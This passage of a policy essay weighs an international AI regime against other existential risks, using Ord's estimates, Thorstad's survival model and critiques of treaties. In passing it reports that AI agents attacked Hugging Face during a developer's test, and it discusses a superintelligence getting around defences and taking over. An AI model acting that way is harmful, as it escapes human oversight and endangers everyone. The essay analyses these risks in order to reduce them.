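Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the AI figure could be 3% or 30%. A forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, calls even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. It also points out that Ord doesn't say exactly what "unaligned AI" includes. He mostly describes an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-run future. If the 1 in 10 includes the slow slide, even a regime that stopped every rogue system would leave some of that risk. Ord's figures also assume that people will make a serious effort to reduce the dangers, so the figures may already reflect part of the reduction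 a regime would achieve.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new risk estimates because he believed none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were well below the worst path scientists had modelled, and that nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. For pandemics and AI, he saw changes in both directions. One encouraging change was that the leading AI systems were by then language models, which are not inherently agents. That is less reassuring now that developers have turned them into agents, as Ord expected, and some of those agents have attacked Hugging Face.

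### What removing the AI risk adds

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, examines a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and the chance of extinction in each century, *r*, never changes. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of these chances multiplied by *v*:

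*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth *v* times the number of further centuries humanity can expect to survive. Ord's estimates give the following results.

| Danger removed | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6*v* | – |
| AI, for one century | 5.1*v* | 0.5*v* |
| Engineered pandemics, for good | 5.7*v* | 1.1*v* |
| Everything except AI, for good | 9.0*v* | 4.4*v* |
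| AI, for good | 10.5*v* | 5.9*v* |
| AI and engineered pandemics, for good | 17.0*v* | 12.4*v* |

Supporters of an AI regime can point out that making AI safe for good would more than double the value of the future, and would add more than removing every other danger combined. It would also make work on other risks more worthwhile. Ending the risk from engineered pandemics adds 1.1*v* while the AI risk remains, but 6.5*v* if AI is already safe, because avoiding a pandemic achieves little if AI destroys the world soon afterwards.

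Critics can cite the same table, because even with AI safe, the world would still face a risk of almost 9% every century and would have less than an even chance of lasting eight more centuries. Removing a risk also adds more value when the other risks are smaller. Removing the risk of nuclear war would add only about 0.03*v* today, but about 170*v* if nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage were the only dangers left. Making AI safe and stopping there would therefore miss most of the benefit.

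Critics can also point out that removing AI risk for one century is worth far less than removing it permanently. An AI regime would have to last nearly eight centuries to provide half the gain of a permanent one. The oldest international organisation still operating, which manages shipping on the Rhine, dates from 1815. Thorstad accepts that institutions founded today might reduce risk for several centuries, but doubts that they or their successors would last for millions of years.

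Even removing every danger for one century would add exactly *v* in this model, because humanity would face the same risks afterwards. Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is high should not claim that reducing it has astronomical value. A treaty can still be worth signing, because a gain of 0.5*v* is equivalent to fifty more years of civilisation, which few other policies could match.

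These results depend heavily on the estimate for AI. The next table keeps Ord's other figures and changes only that one.

| AI risk per century | Gain from making AI safe for good | Gain from ending engineered pandemics while the AI risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1*v* | 5.0*v* |
| 10% | 5.9*v* | 1.1*v* |
| 50% | 9.7*v* | 0.05*v* |

Someone who puts the AI risk at 1% should prioritize pandemics if both are equally hard to prevent, while someone who puts it at 50% should work on almost nothing but AI until that risk is under control. Many arguments about whether AI rules are "enough" are probably disagreements about how large the AI risk is.

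### If the danger rises or falls

Few people expect the risk to stay the same forever. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humanity might be passing through a "time of perils", in which its power has outgrown its wisdom, and that the risk would become very low if humanity survived this period.

That would greatly increase the value of acting now. If the total risk stays at 18% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, making AI safe for the first century alone would add about 75*v* instead of 0.5*v*, because more of the possible futures would reach the safe period. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the gain falls back to about 0.5*v*, since humanity would almost certainly not survive it. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. That person should spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts a weekend, but it makes more sense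 to enjoy the time left if the danger lasts a year.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, people who grow richer care less about extra consumption and more about survival, so they eventually spend enough on safety to push the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that new technology, rather than consumption, causes most of the danger, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also direct them towards it. Societies in the model also spend the right amount on safety, whereas in reality each country would prefer to leave the expense to others. An AI treaty would help with this last problem, at least for one technology.

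International cooperation might itself end the dangerous period. A country with 5% of the world's people suffers about 5% of the harm from a global disaster, so a united world would have twenty times as much reason to prevent one. Thorstad thinks this increase is still far too small to give removing one risk astronomical value.

A reply to him, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that nobody can confidently rule out very long survival. The calculation doesn't require much confidence in long survival either. If the risk has only a one-in-ten chance of falling to 0.1% after this century, and otherwise stays at 18%, making AI safe for this century is worth almost 10*v*. Most of that value comes from the optimistic case. People who distrust large gains with small probabilities may not want to rely on it, though one in ten is not a very small probability.

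The risk could also rise, as Bostrom suggests with his urn analogy. Suppose that from the next century onwards, new inventions double the danger from everything except AI. A permanent AI regime would then add about 2*v* instead of 5.9*v*. The regime would still be worthwhile, but it would lose two-thirds of its value because nobody had dealt with the other inventions.

### When one danger affects another

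The calculations so far also assume the dangers are independent, but AI can make other dangers worse. If a halt to more capable AI also removed a third of the risk from engineered pandemics and from unforeseen inventions, the future would be worth about 14*v* instead of 10.5*v*.

A halt would also give up some of AI's help against other dangers, but the world would still be safer unless this loss at least doubled the danger from everything else. The regime's own power could also add risk. If it doubled Ord's estimate of 1 in 50 for the group of risks that includes permanent dictatorship, the future would be worth 8.5*v*. That is less than the 10.5*v* from removing AI risk without this side effect, but much more than the 4.6*v* if AI risk remains.

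Ord's estimates count only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers, so a nuclear war that killed two billion people would hardly count if the survivors recovered. Ord says he didn't rate nuclear war higher because scientists know of no way today's arsenals could cause extinction. Anyone who gives more weight to people alive today, or who uses Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population, should treat nuclear weapons as a much larger part of the problem.

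Other dangers can make it more valuable to prevent a disaster that people survive, whereas in the extinction model they make prevention less valuable. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two future disasters, each of which would halve consumption. If only one threatened, society would be willing to give up 33% of its consumption to prevent it. If both threatened, it would give up 40% to prevent just one, because people who had already lost half would find it harder to lose half of the rest.

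Society would pay 60% of consumption to prevent both disasters, however, rather than twice 40%, because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful. If preventing each disaster cost 35% of consumption, society would do best to prevent exactly one, even though either would be worth preventing on its own. Martin and Pindyck find that this interaction matters only when the measures are very expensive or very numerous. Counting AI chips would cost little by comparison, but a halt lasting decades might mean giving up a large part of future income. A government could then reasonably decide that it couldn't afford an equally strict regime for every other danger.

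Governments still have to decide how to divide money among the cheaper measures. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent dangers so as to maximise the chance of surviving them all. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. Suppose the chances of surviving two dangers are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, which is better than the 3.2% chance from raising the second to 80%.

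This effect is small at Ord's levels of risk. Improving the odds of surviving AI by one percentage point would be worth only about 11% more than doing the same for nuclear war. In an online discussion of the study, Elga agreed that the difference is modest when humanity is more than 90% likely to survive each danger. How easily governments can reduce each risk matters more. Ord's table puts the risk of nuclear war at only 0.1%, so even a perfect nuclear treaty couldn't reduce it by a full point. The risk from AI could fall further, though nobody knows how hard it would be to reduce it by a point.

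### What extra time is worth

A regime that lasted only a few years could still help if people used the time well. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, made this case in lectures in November 2026. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, and that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance would be "something like a coin flip". He stresses that any such estimate is a personal judgement. He would probably slow AI development now, until there is enough security and governance to slow it further when it matters most.

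Ord's estimates suggest that a one-year delay would lower total risk if it reduced the AI risk from 10% to 9.9%. This holds even on the assumption least favourable to waiting, that a safe superintelligence would immediately end every other danger. Each year of delay would then expose the world to those dangers for another year, adding about 0.09 percentage points of risk.

This leaves out people who would die while waiting for cures. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of the world's population. On the extreme assumption that superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many people alive today as would die during the delay. That is a much higher standard, but a delay could plausibly meet it if the risk is anywhere near 50% and researchers are making progress.

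If researchers learn nothing and governments build nothing during the delay, it only postpones the danger. The delay could even increase the danger if careful developers stop while reckless ones continue. A short agreement therefore needs a plan for using the time, such as training inspectors, improving security at AI companies and testing alignment methods on existing models.

### One treaty now or a wider one later

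No government has proposed a workable single regime for all dangerous technologies, though some people would prefer one. Bostrom's remedies would require worldwide surveillance and a global authority, and states that can't agree on rules for killer robots are unlikely to accept either. It is also hard to see what inspectors would look for when nobody has foreseen the danger.

As a rough comparison, making AI safe for one century adds 0.5*v* in the model, while removing every danger for one century adds *v*. The choice need not be all or nothing, but if governments could attempt only one regime, the comprehensive one would be better only if it were at least half as likely to succeed as the AI regime. At present it looks far less likely than that.

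An AI regime might also expand to cover other risks, as the ozone treaty did when its parties extended it at Kigali to chemicals that don't harm ozone. Ord hopes that international norms, followed by treaties and institutions, could over several decades produce "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. In that case an AI treaty would be an early step, and its value would include whatever governments learned from it about inspecting and trusting one another.

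This kind of growth is not automatic. The chemicals added at Kigali came from the same industry as the old ones, so the existing panels already understood them. Chip inspectors, however, would know little about pathogens. Inspectors have enforced the ban on chemical weapons since 1997, but states have never used that success to create an inspectorate for biological weapons. Governments could make expansion easier by including a procedure for adding new subjects in the original AI treaty, but every extra power would give them another reason not to sign.

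### Preparing for many dangers at once

An alternative is to prepare for catastrophe in general. Sepasspour (2023) argues in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* that nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced technology share causes such as geopolitical competition and economic growth. Rumtin Sepasspour co-founded Global Shield, an organisation that promotes this approach. A later report, *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, starts from the criticism that governments tend to deal with one danger at a time and so miss measures that would help against several.

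Emergency food supplies, for example, could keep people alive after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or a pandemic that stopped trade. A 2022 US law requires the government to assess a range of global catastrophic risks together and to plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe.

General preparation is attractive because a disaster causes extinction only if several defences fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people fail to prevent some disaster, a 50% chance that they then fail to contain it, and a 50% chance that too few then survive to recover. The chance of extinction is 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%. Halving any of the three probabilities halves the chance of extinction, so governments can choose whichever is cheapest to reduce. Better food supplies would make it more likely that enough people survive to recover from many different disasters, including ones nobody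 has thought of.

Like fire precautions, this works much less well against a hostile superintelligence, which could look for ways around each defence. In a takeover as Christiano describes it, even a president would be as powerless to stop the AI systems as a private citizen facing the US military. If containment and recovery were both almost certain to fail, a 10% chance of failing to prevent the takeover would mean nearly a 10% chance of permanent loss. Preparing for all hazards could reduce much of the danger that an AI regime leaves behind, but it can't replace prevention for the largest risk in Ord's table.

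Some measures against pandemics have similar advantages. Ord is enthusiastic about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Laboratories could test wastewater or the air in airports and notice an unfamiliar sequence spreading before doctors saw many patients. Like cleaner indoor air, it would work wherever the pathogen came from. It also requires very little agreement between rivals, since any country can start on its own.

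### Resilience instead of restriction

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, their main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They see AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform society, but over decades, which gives people time to adapt.

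"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to change how they work. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers couldn't safely let them learn from crashes.

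Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They warn that drastic measures to control it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For instance, a strict licensing regime could leave a few large companies in charge of AI and make everyone depend on the same few models. This would create the kind of shared weakness that made banks dangerous before 2008.

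Their evidence on adoption is good, but it is about how quickly customers start using AI. They say that the risks, like the benefits, come mainly from deployment. But the attack on Hugging Face came from a developer's own test, with no customer involved. And if an AI system improved itself inside a laboratory, the time factories take to reorganise would not slow it down.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities for the alternatives. Even if they are right about the median, the case for a regime depends on how likely the worse outcomes are. Someone could agree that AI will probably be a normal technology and still accept Ord's estimate of 1 in 10. Rejecting a regime on these grounds requires believing that loss of control is very unlikely, or that resilience would be enough if it happened.

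The two approaches overlap in the near term. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. Incident reports and a register of large data centres would help with that, and would also help governments prepare for a stricter regime without yet imposing its burdens. The approaches conflict over whether to ban large training runs before governments know which view is correct.

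### Complacency and diverted effort

A treaty on AI might make governments and voters think they had dealt with the danger, as may have happened after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. That treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which addressed the most visible harm, radioactive fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. American protest against nuclear weapons faded, though the war in Vietnam also drew activists away. The treaty didn't prevent further agreements, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later.

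Experiments have found a similar effect on a smaller scale. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a small measure that enrolled households in green electricity by default. The researchers could remove the effect, partly by explaining how little the small measure would achieve. Supporting a tax in an experiment is very different from negotiating a treaty, but the result suggests governments should say plainly what an AI agreement leaves out.

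Small measures can also lead to larger ones. Psychologists use the term "foot in the door" for the idea that people who have agreed to a minor request may be more likely to accept a major one. But a 1983 review of experiments on this effect found mixed results, so a weak AI treaty is not a reliable way to get a strong one.

Political effort is limited too. Few experts work on arms control, and they depend on a small number of funders. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction before it withdrew, and that experts then had to find other careers. An AI regime would need many of the same negotiators and inspectors, and might hire them away.

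The loss from diverting effort depends on which danger people neglect. If neglect tripled Ord's 0.1% risk from nuclear weapons, the loss would be only about 0.2*v* of the 5.9*v* gained by making AI safe for good, though the harm to people alive today could be far greater. If neglect tripled the risk from engineered pandemics to 10%, more than four-fifths of the gain would disappear. Governments that negotiate an AI regime should therefore be especially careful not to divert money or staff from biosecurity.

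Work on AI need not entirely displace work on other dangers, because a crisis can create new political will. But Ord learned from Covid that it doesn't last. Countries cooperated for a few months before old divisions returned, and spending on defences against the next pandemic was disappointing even while people remembered the last one. If an AI disaster led to a similar period of cooperation, diplomats would have little time to draft a treaty from scratch. They would do better with a text and trained inspectors already prepared.
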